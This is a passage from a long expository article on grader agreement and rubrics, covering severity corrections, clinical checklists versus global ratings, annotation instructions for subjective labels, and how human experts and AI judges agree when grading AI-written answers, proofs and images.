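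A rubric can change which group looks stricter. In Zribi and Smaoui's study, novices went back to the scoring criteria more often than experienced raters did, and Barkaoui found that the type of scale affected novices more than experienced raters. If novices follow the rubric closely while experienced graders partly keep their own standards, the experienced graders will look strict under a lenient rubric and could look lenient under a demanding one. Finding a difference in severity under one rubric therefore doesn't show that it would hold under another.

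### When to correct for severity

If an experienced grader marks every essay one point lower than colleagues do, an organiser can add the point back. The Rasch model generalises this correction by estimating the quality of the work with each grader's severity removed. Meadows and Billington report that Lunz, Stahl and Wright applied the model to the judges of a laboratory-skills examination. The judges still differed significantly in severity after a three-hour training session, and Lunz and colleagues concluded that no amount of training would make judges equally severe.

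Adjusting marks for each grader's severity is much more useful than adjusting them for experience. Among the Malaysian teachers, individual severity varied by about one logit, and 42 scores per teacher were enough to estimate it to within about 0.2 logits. Adjusting marks by years of rating experience would have left nearly all the unfairness in place.

A correction for severity works only if each rater's severity stays constant. Eckes cites a study in which differences between groups of raters persisted over three years. But Meadows and Billington describe an experiment by Congdon and McQueen in which 16 examiners marked writing for seven days, and ten of them were significantly more severe or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found that raters drifted towards the average over five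 successive periods. With that kind of drift, a single correction for the whole week would be too small at the start and too large at the end. Estimating severity separately for each day solves this, but it requires enough shared scripts every day.

Correcting for severity by adding a fixed amount to a grader's marks also works only if the grader is equally severe with all the work. The less experienced Thai teachers were lenient to some classes and severe to others, so this correction would not remove the advantage of being marked by one's own teacher. A model can include a separate term for each combination of grader and class, but each term is then estimated from fewer essays.

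A more basic problem is that matching graders' pass rates can increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose an organiser knows only that A passed 55% of the proofs and B passed 70%, and decides that both should pass about 63%. A then has to pass 8 more proofs, all of them flawed, because A failed only flawed proofs. B has to fail 7 more, and if the organiser picks them at random from the 70 that B passed, about 5 will be sound. Before the correction, A and B made 25 wrong decisions between them, all of them flawed proofs that passed. Afterwards they make about 36.

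In this case A's severity was informative, and the correction removed that information. More elaborate models have the same problem if they are fitted only to the scores. The hierarchical rater model, which Patz (2002) describes, treats the correct score as unknown and estimates each rater's severity and consistency separately. If eight out of ten raters miss an error, such a model will tend to classify the two who found it as severe. Correcting this requires work with known errors.

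Correcting scores for a grader's severity is therefore safest when graders tested on work with known errors find about the same number, or when the quality being judged has no hidden faults, as with the overall impression of a speech. It is riskiest in mathematics, programming and clinical work, where a strict grader may have noticed an error that others missed. Even a sound correction needs the consent of those it affects, and candidates who fail only because of it will want an explanation. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training*, a study of people who assess aircrews, proposes adjusting scores by each rater's estimated severity, provided the parties involved accept it.

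For proofs and programs, another check takes less work. The organiser asks the strict grader to point to the fault and shows it to the other graders. If they had missed it and agree that the step is wrong, their marks need changing. If they had already seen it and thought it trivial, the disagreement is about standards, and the group can settle how many points to deduct for the fault before anyone adjusts a score.

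## Can graders agree and still be wrong?

A strict grader can be right when all the others agree on the wrong mark, but good scores still require agreement, because when two graders give different marks, at least one of them is wrong. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, adds that unreliable scores weaken any conclusion drawn from them. In a large group of graders whose marks correlate with each other at *r* on average, the average correlation between a grader's marks and the true quality of the work can't be much higher than √*r*. The median correlation between pairs of the 53 readers in Diederich's experiment was 0.31, so a typical reader's grades could correlate with quality at no more than about 0.56, however one defines quality.

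High agreement between graders doesn't show that their grades are right. Suppose a physics department wants to know which of its 100 students understand circular motion, and 50 of them do. It sets the stone problem with a rubric whose only criterion is a final answer of 1292 N. Of the 50 students who understand, 35 reach that answer and 15 make arithmetic mistakes. Of the 50 who don't understand, 15 reach it through mistakes that cancel. Any two graders using this rubric will agree on all 100 solutions, and both will be wrong about the same 30 students.

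Now suppose the graders read the reasoning instead, and each judges 80% of the students correctly, with independent errors that are equally common in both directions.

| | Answer-only rubric | Reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement between two graders | 100% | 68% |
| Cohen's kappa | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Students one grader judges correctly | 70% | 80% |
| Students a majority of three graders judges correctly | 70% | 90% |

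The graders with the rubric agree far more but are right less often. Adding more of them doesn't help, because the rubric leads them all to make the same errors, and a majority vote removes only errors that differ between graders.

To find the fault, the department would need evidence from outside the grading, such as an interview with each student. A panel's reference scores would help only if the panel judged the students' understanding correctly.

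### Checklists and experts' impressions

Clinical examinations provide some outside evidence, because examiners usually know how much training each candidate has had. If a scoring method works, more experienced doctors should on average score higher. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates perform a task at each of several timed stations, often with an actor as the patient. The examiner may use a checklist of specific actions or a global rating scale, which covers broad qualities of the performance and can be used for many tasks. Researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about which is better.

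Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*, tested 53 surgery residents one to six years into their specialist training. Each resident performed simulated operations at eight stations, and two surgeons marked every station. One filled in a task checklist and then a global rating scale, while the other used only the global scale.

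Across the eight stations, the residents' scores had a reliability of 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for global ratings that followed a checklist and 0.85 for global ratings without one. These figures measure how consistently a resident scored from one station to the next, not how well two surgeons agreed. The checklist would have needed about 17 stations to reach 0.89, according to the usual formula for how reliability increases with test length.

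Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training. Adding the global ratings from the same surgeons raised this to 71%. Surgeons might have rated residents higher just because they recognised them as senior, which would make the global scale look better than it was. But Regehr and colleagues found a very similar pattern when they used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations, where seniority should matter less. They recommended global ratings by experts. All the examiners were qualified surgeons, so the result does not show that novices could use the global scale equally well.

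The following year, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) made a stronger claim in the title of their paper, *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. The likely reason is that an experienced doctor can reach a diagnosis with a few well-chosen questions. If a checklist has 20 items and only eight matter for this patient, a student who asks all 20 earns full marks and a doctor who asks the right eight earns 40%. Two examiners could agree on every item for both candidates and still rank them in the wrong order. In a follow-up, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) videotaped 14 clinical clerks, 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians interviewing simulated patients, to find out how an expert's interview differs from a novice's.

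Wood and Pugh write that the claim became a doctrine in medical education even though it rested mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from three examinations of internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations. Ratings rose while checklist scores did not at only one station. A psychiatric interview may be an unusual task, because a good interviewer follows the patient's lead more than a fixed list allows.

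A 2015 systematic review pooled 45 studies that used both checklists and global ratings to assess doctors and trainees in simulations. The two types of score correlated at 0.76.

| Pooled reliability | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Between items on the same form | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Raters agreed about equally well with checklists and global scales, and the two usually had similar evidence of validity, including how well they separated trainees at different levels. Global scales may be more consistent between stations, but this is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Their greater consistency between items may not be a merit, because an examiner who forms one impression and repeats it on every line (the halo effect) will also produce very consistent items. The checklist figure for consistency between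 items comes from only four studies, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.84.

Results from single examinations vary more than these averages suggest. In *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating*, a study of simulated paediatric emergencies, both instruments had inter-rater reliability above 0.9, and scores on both rose slightly with training. In *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training*, a study of 144 residents on an emergency course, the checklist's inter-rater ICC was only 0.30 for whether residents acted correctly and 0.39 for whether they acted in time. Checklist scores did not correlate significantly with a knowledge test (0.14), while global ratings did (0.27). Neither correlation is high, and the difference between them could be due to chance, so they are weak evidence for either method.

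Much may depend on what the checklist asks. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, cite earlier research on physical examinations in which scores generalised better when the items helped to distinguish between competing diagnoses than when they covered everything a doctor might check. For a patient with chest pain, pressing on the chest wall helps to distinguish a muscle strain from a heart problem, but looking in the ears does not. A checklist limited to useful steps gives students no extra marks for doing everything else.

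Editing a rubric to raise agreement can also change what it measures. In *Development of a pain management competency assessment for physiotherapy students*, the researchers kept three of five stations, partly because examiners agreed on them, and then removed or clarified ambiguous items. The ICCs for single examiners rose from 0.66–0.83 to 0.73–0.86. Clarifying an item does no harm if the new wording keeps its meaning, but removing an item that was ambiguous because the skill is hard to describe makes the assessment less complete. The ICC rises in both cases, so someone has to judge separately whether the discarded items mattered.

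### When the criteria themselves are wrong

Developers of AI systems often use rubrics to decide which of two answers is better. A language model can write the rubric, apply it, or both, and a model that grades other models' answers is called an AI judge. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the source of the rubric matters. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already labelled the better one, and favours difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Expert annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers.

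In one experiment, two people experienced in evaluating language models judged a random sample of 100 pairs, once with human-written rubrics and once with rubrics written by a version of Google's Gemini. They chose the correct answer 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with the model-written ones. Guessing would give 50%. As the judge, Gemini scored 83% with the human-written rubrics and 54% with the model-written ones.

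The 31-point gap is far too large to be chance, but the experiment didn't test the annotators without a rubric. They might have done better than 61% using their own judgement, in which case the model-written criteria misled them, or they might have found these pairs hard without good guidance. The sampled pairs were also chosen to mislead, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary ones. Newer models may write better criteria than the version of Gemini tested.

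Zhang and colleagues report how often the annotators were right, but not how often they chose the same answer. Their accuracy still limits how often they can disagree. Two people who are each right on 92 of 100 pairs make 16 errors between them, so they can disagree on at most 16 pairs. Two people who are each right on 61 make 78 errors, so they could disagree on as many as 78 pairs, or on none if they make the same errors.

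One request in the benchmark shows how a rubric could lead graders to make the same error. A user asks what savings of 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The total would be about 291,000 at 3% a year and about 519,000 at 5%. The human-written rubric rewards an answer that asks for the missing rate. The model-written rubric scores the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% and rejects one that asks. Two careful graders could agree on whether the arithmetic is right, and following that criterion would lead both to prefer the answer with the invented rate.

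Han and Kim (2026) found in *Agreement Without Alignment*, a study of five AI judges from three companies, that making a rubric clearer doesn't necessarily fix this. They had a language model split each rubric into small criteria, and identified the ones on which the judges disagreed most. The model then rewrote those criteria once, without seeing any human scores. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way. Han and Kim set their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation, but recorded the plan in their own files, not in an outside registry.

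The rewriting raised agreement among the judges on one of the three collections of graded work, a set of news summaries. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.58 to 0.65, while rewriting the control criteria left it at 0.57. Han and Kim compared the judges with experts using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.50 before the rewriting and 0.49 after. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.04 to 0.02, so a small gain is possible, but not one comparable to the gain in agreement among the judges.

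Rewriting the criteria had no clear effect on either kind of agreement for medical conversations or general chat. Han and Kim had rewritten only 5 of the 34 criteria for the medical conversations, covering 15% of the graded items. Three of the five judges were from the same model family as the model that rewrote the criteria, which may have helped them interpret the new wording the same way.

A plausible reason for the result is that an ambiguous criterion has several possible readings, and clarifying it commits every judge to one of them. If "relevance" could mean either including the main facts or leaving out minor ones, the rewritten criterion will have only one of those meanings, and nothing in the procedure shows the model which one the experts meant. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a few human scores or the original instructions to decide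 how to resolve them. Likewise, if human novices disagree about a criterion, whoever rewrites it would need to know what it was supposed to capture.

They also found that two of the AI judges agreed on a plainly wrong verdict. In a preliminary check, one criterion required that a response not ask the user for more information, but both judges passed a response that consisted entirely of questions. One of them correctly explained that the response broke the rule, then recorded a pass, apparently because the criterion was phrased as a negative.

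Han and Kim report that a 2026 method by Chen and colleagues, CalibratedRubric, brought AI judges closer to human scores on another benchmark by discarding the criteria on which the judges disagreed instead of rewriting them. In a 2026 geometric analysis by Mukherjee and colleagues, however, AI judges could agree with each other as much as people agree with each other and still agree much less with people.

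### The critics' case and a reply

Some educators, including the education writer Alfie Kohn, think the agreement rubrics produce is itself the problem. In *The Trouble with Rubrics*, Kohn (2006) worries more about rubrics succeeding than failing. Graders who accept someone else's narrow criteria can reach the same rating, and then "we can all learn to give a 4 to exactly the same things". He quotes the researcher Linda Mabry, who observed that scorers agree more easily about spelling and organisation than about other qualities. Rubrics therefore tend to favour spelling and organisation, and teachers and students come to value them more. Mabry also cited research in which essays that complied with the rubric scored higher but were "vacuous".

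ASCD's *The View from Somewhere* describes how the writing researcher Bob Broad spent a year listening to a university English department discuss student work and identified 89 categories of things the professors valued. A typical rubric has four to seven. The comparison overstates how much rubrics leave out, because Broad counted a whole department's remarks over a year, and no professor would weigh 89 qualities in one essay. But it makes it likely that some essays have merits their rubric doesn't list.

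Sadler makes the most careful version of the argument, limiting it to work with no single correct answer, such as essays, designs and performances, and to rubrics that score preset criteria separately. He contends that even graders who made no mistakes would give many works a different grade with such a rubric than by judging them as a whole, because the separate criteria often miss what is special about a piece. If he is right, training graders to apply the rubric more consistently would not make the two grades match.

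Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined 27 publications that criticised rubrics and sorted 93 passages from them into six themes. Jonsson had also co-written the favourable 2007 review. With a few exceptions, they found the evidence behind the criticisms neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and many assumed that teachers use rubrics only for high-stakes tests or final grades.

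According to Campbell and Bokhove's *Revitalising rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson attribute the narrowing of teaching to high stakes rather than to rubrics. In reply to the criticism that students write only to satisfy the criteria, they cite studies in which students used rubrics to understand what teachers expected and to regulate their own work. They consider Sadler's evidence mainly anecdotal. A later review by Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (2025), found that rubrics helped students most when teachers explained them and students could revise their work after feedback.

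These replies defend rubrics better for learning than for grading. According to Campbell and Bokhove, the remaining criticisms largely disappear if teachers use rubrics to guide students instead of to award marks. But agreement between graders matters most when the marks count, and for that use the reply shows mainly that the critics had not proved their case. Zhang and colleagues have since produced more direct evidence, though it concerns bad criteria and not rubrics as such. Rezaei and Lovorn's results support a different worry, because their graders misapplied a sensible criterion by giving an essay credit for citations it didn't contain.

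Graders may also follow rubrics less closely than supporters or critics of rubrics assume. In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) had twelve lecturers at two British universities think aloud while grading two assignments each. The lecturers judged the work as a whole. Many did not use the written criteria, and those who did mostly turned to them afterwards to refine, check or justify a mark. If graders consult a rubric only at the end, it can do little to narrow or align their judgement.

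### When disagreement is the information

Sometimes a researcher wants to study how people's judgements differ, and a rubric that makes them agree would remove those differences. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of instructions for people who label text. Prescriptive instructions ask everyone to apply one standard, which is what a social media company needs to enforce its content policy. Descriptive instructions ask for each person's own view, which is what a researcher needs to study what different people find hateful.

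Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Exact agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? With a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? With detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

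Detailed guidelines made people agree, but a short definition produced no more agreement than asking for their personal feelings. The people with the short definition also disagreed about much the same posts as those giving their own view, which suggests that they filled the gaps with their own opinions. The experiment shows that a group can apply a written standard consistently, but it doesn't test whether the standard is good. The kappa of 0.78 would be possible even if most of the 60 people rejected the definition. Röttger and colleagues see written guidelines as one safeguard, because outsiders can read them and object.

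Without a prescribed standard, a low kappa no longer means poor work. It may reflect differences that matter, as in research they cite in which annotators who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A majority vote would hide such a pattern. If 6 of 20 people find a post hateful, the majority label is "not hateful", even if all six belong to the group the post is about.

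Low agreement can also come from carelessness, and kappa can't distinguish that from real differences of opinion. Showing people some of the same posts again weeks later would help tell them apart. Someone who changes half of their answers is probably guessing, while someone who repeats them has a settled view that others don't share. Describing the range of views in a population is also expensive. One study that Röttger and colleagues mention collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 posts.

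*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends choosing between the two kinds of instructions based on what the data is for, and using the prescriptive kind for content moderation. In medicine, Han and Kim cite a 2026 analysis by Borgohain and Mariathas of how physicians disagreed when grading AI answers to health questions. A judge cannot match every physician on an answer that physicians grade differently.

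## What happens when people grade the outputs of AI systems?

Researchers grade AI outputs to find out whether a system is improving and to test AI judges. Both uses depend on human graders, who may not agree with each other. Agreement is also hard to measure on AI outputs, because several models often answer the same question fluently and about equally well, and coefficients such as the ICC drop when the work varies little in quality.

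### Experts judging advice and counselling

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 practising managers rated ten business recommendations by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one problem, a company has built an AI companion and its test users are becoming emotionally dependent on it. The company can expand fast, launch with limits and warnings, or require medical oversight. Gemini recommended limits and warnings. The managers scored each recommendation from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether it respected the constraints in the task, whether they agreed with the action, whether a company could carry it out, and how well the reasoning supported it.

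The managers' scores barely correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.158 across the 120 possible pairs of managers and a range from −0.24 to 0.88. But their average scores on the four criteria were between 4.45 and 4.66 out of 5, so most of the scores must have been 4s and 5s. If two people each gave 5s to a random 58% of the items and 4s to the rest, their scores would have a correlation of about zero, yet they would match about half the time and never differ by more than a point. So the managers may well have agreed that most of the recommendations were good, even though they did not agree on which were better.

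Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested whether an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could stand in for the managers. Its scores correlated at 0.715 with the managers' average, which they compare with the 0.158 between individual managers. That comparison makes the judge look better than it should, because an average of 16 people's scores is much more reliable than one person's. By the usual formula, a single manager's scores would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge still did better than that, but it graded much more harshly, averaging 3.53 against the managers' 4.58, and only 57.5% of its scores fell within a point of the managers' average.

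Experts in the same study agreed well when the question had a definite answer. Three management academics read 15 business tasks in which the researchers had planted ambiguities, and identified the types of ambiguity from a list of four. Fleiss' kappa was 0.73, and each academic's answers matched the planted types 80% to 93% of the time. The academics and the managers were different people doing different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it resembles the difference between short statistics answers and essays in earlier studies.

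Counselling experts agreed little even though their scores were not all near the top of the scale. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts, 11 of them with at least ten years' counselling experience, read 18 counselling sessions in Japanese in which AI models played both counsellor and client. The experts scored each session from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, on four criteria from a coding manual for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients voice their own reasons to change. They also scored overall quality. In the manual, "change talk" means a client's arguments for changing, and "sustain talk" means arguments for staying the same.

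| Criterion | ICC, one expert | ICC, average of 15 experts | ICC, average of 9 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging change talk | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Softening sustain talk | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Partnership | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Overall quality | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The last column follows from the first and is the more realistic guide to the panel's reliability, because each session had only 8 to 10 raters. One expert's overall score was an unreliable measure of a session, but the panel's average was fairly dependable. These ICCs count differences in how severely raters score as error, so a calibration session might have raised them, but Kiuchi and colleagues didn't hold one. In earlier studies, coders who used the full manual trained for about 40 hours, and their agreement on some criteria was still only fair.

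More training would not have fixed the ratings for softening sustain talk, because the simulated clients showed so little resistance that the experts had almost nothing to judge. The experts described the clients as compliant and repetitive, and scored their naturalness at 4.65 out of 10.

The panel's average still separated the two versions of the counsellor, both played by GPT-4 Turbo. The experts gave the version with a one-line instruction 2.39 overall, and the version with a detailed procedure for reflecting back what the client said 3.22. Three of the four AI judges reversed that order. GPT-5.5 gave the one-line version 4.61 and the detailed version 4.14, Claude Fable 5 gave them 4.44 and 3.97, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave them 4.03 and 3.97, nearly a tie. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with the experts' ranking, at 4.72 and 4.92, but it was the least consistent judge, with an ICC of 0.51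 between its own repeated overall scores, compared with 0.72 to 0.82 for the other three. Choosing AI judges by their consistency would therefore have favoured those that preferred the version the experts rated lower. These ICCs are not directly comparable with a single expert's 0.25, which measures agreement with other people, a harder test than agreeing with oneself.

Physicians also disagree about AI answers, even when they answer yes-or-no questions. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on HealthBench (2025), a test of AI answers to health questions. Physicians judged whether answers met specific criteria, and OpenAI compared each physician's judgements with the others' to set a standard for an AI judge. GPT-4.1 matched the physicians better than the average physician did on five of the seven themes, so physicians' agreement with each other was not a demanding standard, even for a model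 from early 2025.

### Grading proofs

Graders should agree more easily on mathematical proofs, because a step either follows or doesn't. Three groups of researchers have built large collections of AI-written proofs with human grades, each using a different scale and giving its graders different guidance.

| | Gonzalez and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Dekoninck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
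| Proofs | More than 1,300, university level | 435, from competitions | 5,062, from competitions |
| Graders | 48 with doctoral-level training | 5 with competition experience | 13 who reached or nearly reached the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Scale | Six tiers from 0 to 1 | 0 to 7 | Correct or incorrect |
| Guidance | A rubric for each problem | A marking scheme for each problem | One set of guidelines for all proofs |
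| Second grader | Whenever possible | 41% of proofs | About 10% of proofs |

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, collected 272 problems in fields such as analysis, number theory and graph theory, and had five AI models attempt each one. The grading took more than 1,000 hours and went as follows:

1. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted a rubric for the problem, and Gemini 3.0 Pro checked the draft.
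2. Human experts revised the rubric until it matched the way they graded that problem.
3. An evaluator who had published in the field gave the proof a score, justified it and marked where the errors were.
4. Whenever possible, a second expert graded the proof independently, and a third settled any disagreement.

The six scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A proof passes if it scores at least 0.9, so the distinction between 0.75 and 0.9 matters most. Under the general standard, a proof gets 0.9 if it has one small oversight, such as failing to explain a fact, and 0.75 if it has one small logical error that doesn't affect the rest of the proof.

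One problem shows how hard that line is to apply. It concerns a network of *n* points and a positive constant α. Any set of exactly *n*/2 points has at least *n*/2 + α*n* neighbours. The problem then gives a list of sets, each containing at least (1 − α)*n* of the points, and asks for a proof that someone moving from neighbour to neighbour can land in each set in turn. The standard proof keeps track of all the points that such a walk could have reached so far and shows that there are always at least *n*/2 of them. Those points have at least *n*/2 + α*n* neighbours, the next set has at least (1 − α)*n* points, and the network has only *n* points, so the overlap is at least

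(*n*/2 + α*n*) + (1 − α)*n* − *n* = *n*/2

The assumption about neighbours covers only sets of exactly *n*/2 points, and a walk may be able to reach more. A careful proof therefore picks out *n*/2 of the reachable points before using the assumption. The rubric for this problem gives 0.75 to a proof that skips this step, or 0.9 if the author clearly intended it. Whether a grader passes the proof depends on whether they believe the author knew the step or suspect that the author misread the assumption. The professor and the assistant faced the same choice when they graded Solution E, but here a language model wrote the proof.

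The evaluators also applied their own standards. Their rubric let proofs skip steps that any specialist would find trivial, but Gonzalez and colleagues report that evaluators routinely deducted 0.5 or more when a model cited an advanced theorem in place of the central argument. Barkaoui's experienced essay raters departed from their scale in a similar way.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, used the seven-point scale of mathematical olympiads. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the reference solutions to write a marking scheme for each of the 145 problems. One scheme, for a problem about polynomials, gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later steps. It caps the total at 5 if the proof of a key lemma is flawed, and gives no points for merely stating theorems.

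The experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. Because the rest were doubtful, Ma and colleagues told the graders to treat the scheme as a detailed reference for the expected solution and to give credit for valid proofs that took another route. The five graders also agreed on rules for unusual cases during a calibration phase.

Two graders' scores were within one point of each other on 87.5% of the proofs that more than one person graded. Scores picked at random from 0 to 7 would be that close about 34% of the time, or more often if most scores fell near the ends of the scale. About 178 proofs had a second grader, so around 22 received scores at least two points apart. The graders settled disagreements by discussion, and the 87.5% appears to describe their scores before they talked.

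For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked judges to mark each proof correct or incorrect. With only two labels, graders have to agree on how much a correct proof may leave out. The team wrote guidelines defining which omissions, and how many mistakes, were acceptable, so that judges would not grade too strictly. Four experienced judges first tried the guidelines on about 300 proofs, with two judges grading about a third of them, and the team then revised the wording. Judges could decline to grade a proof or flag a verdict as uncertain, and did so for fewer than 3% of the proofs.

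Two judges gave the same verdict on 90.4% of the proofs that both graded. Across the whole collection, the judges accepted 43% of proofs. If they accepted the same share of the double-graded proofs, chance agreement would be 51% and Cohen's kappa about 0.80. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error. The guidelines had apparently settled most questions about the standard, and clearer wording could not keep judges from overlooking errors.

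Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from the 90.4% agreement rate that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, assuming that judges are equally likely to reject a sound proof and to accept a flawed one. Their own review suggests that accepting a flawed proof is more likely, because that is always the result of overlooking an error. If judges never reject a sound proof, and each independently misses a fixed share of the flawed ones, the same 90.4% implies that a judge misses about 8% of flawed proofs and that about 12% of the proofs a judge accepts are flawed. The true figure could be higher still, because two judges who miss the same error are counted as agreeing.

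After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues tried to help judges find errors by showing them a summary in which the model o4-mini pointed out possible gaps but gave no verdict. The judges said that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. To check for bias, the researchers compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This suggests that the judges weren't just adopting the model's opinion. The comparison doesn't show whether they found more errors, because testing that would have required proofs whose errors were already known.

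### Giving the experts' criteria to someone else

Experts are expensive, so developers often write down what the experts know and hire other people to apply it. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that knowledge is lost. In workshops, blind and low-vision people in the UK and people from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu discussed AI-generated images of objects they knew well, such as guide canes or a snake boat from Kerala's festival races. The researchers turned the discussions into rubrics of yes-or-no criteria, and an image counted as appropriate only if it met every criterion.

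The person who had run the workshops and written the rubric then graded 50 new images of each object. A colleague who had not met the participants graded the same images using only the written criteria. The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, estimated by assuming that both graders passed the same share of images.

| Object | Images the rubric's author passed | Exact agreement | Approximate kappa |
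|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 64% | 0.25 |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 88% | 0.2 |
| Pallanguzhi (a board game) | 18% | 92% | 0.7 |
| Mridangam (a drum) | 10% | 94% | 0.7 |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 94% | 0.7 |
| Snake boat | 0% | 100% | Undefined |

Exact agreement was high for every object except the cane, but most of the images were so poor that any grader would have failed them. Agreement on the snake boat was perfect because both graders failed all 50 images. The kappas are uncertain because few images passed. For example, if the second grader passed more braille notetakers than the first, the kappa for that object could be as high as 0.5. The image models drew the cane best, so it had the most borderline images. As image models improve, more objects are likely to have many borderline images, and agreement could fall even if the rubrics and graders stay the same.

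Some disagreements came from loose wording. The cane's rubric said that the body must have "sections that are a white color", and the rubric author's colleague took the plural to mean at least two. Changing the wording to "at least one section" would fix that. Other criteria relied on knowledge that only the author had. The two graders agreed only 58% of the time on the criterion that the saree must not have heavy embellishment. The workshop participants had accepted decoration woven into the gold border but objected to extra decoration on the body. The author remembered this, while the colleague read the criterion as a ban on all embellishment.

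Johnson and colleagues suggest giving graders example images and guidance on borderline cases. Their test had one pair of graders per object, and the second grader in each pair was a member of the research team, not a hired worker. Because nobody graded the 50 images without a rubric, the test shows where written criteria fall short but not how much they helped.

The rubrics also cover only what the participants agreed on. In the workshops, they disagreed about the acceptability of a third of the images. The researchers left out features the participants disagreed on, such as red tape on a cane, which can signal that the user is both deaf and blind. Agreement on the final rubric is therefore partly a result of choosing criteria that were easy to agree on. Letting a model write the criteria also caused problems, as in RubricBench. GPT-4o's rubric for the braille notetaker required a screen,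 which most blind users could not use.

Ma and colleagues ran a version of the four-group test with AI models in place of people. Six models graded the competition proofs with no guidance, with a reference solution, with the marking scheme, or with both. The table shows each model's average distance from the experts' scores, in points out of 7.

| Model | No guidance | Reference solution | Marking scheme |
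|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 |

Without guidance, every model graded too generously, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. A marking scheme helped every model, and it helped the weakest graders most, narrowing the gap between the best and worst grader from 1.3 points to 0.8. The marking scheme also helped more than a reference solution did. It cut DeepSeek-R1's error by more than half, while the reference solution barely helped.

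This pattern is consistent with rubrics helping novices catch up with experts, but it comes from models, which may use written instructions quite differently from human novices. The experts also used the same marking schemes to produce the scores that served as the standard, so a model that follows a scheme will come closer to those scores even where the scheme is wrong.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

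Machine translation has the longest record of comparing trained graders with untrained ones. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared translation systems every year since 2006. By the late 2010s it relied partly on crowd workers, who scored translated sentences from 0 to 100.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators regrade leading English-to-German and Chinese-to-English entries from the 2020 campaign. The translators could see the whole document and used a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which a grader marks each faulty stretch of text, names the type of error, and labels it minor or major. Most minor errors add a penalty of 1 point, and most major ones add 5. Two graders who disagree about a sentence can compare their marks and see whether one missed a mistranslation or both found it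 and rated it differently.

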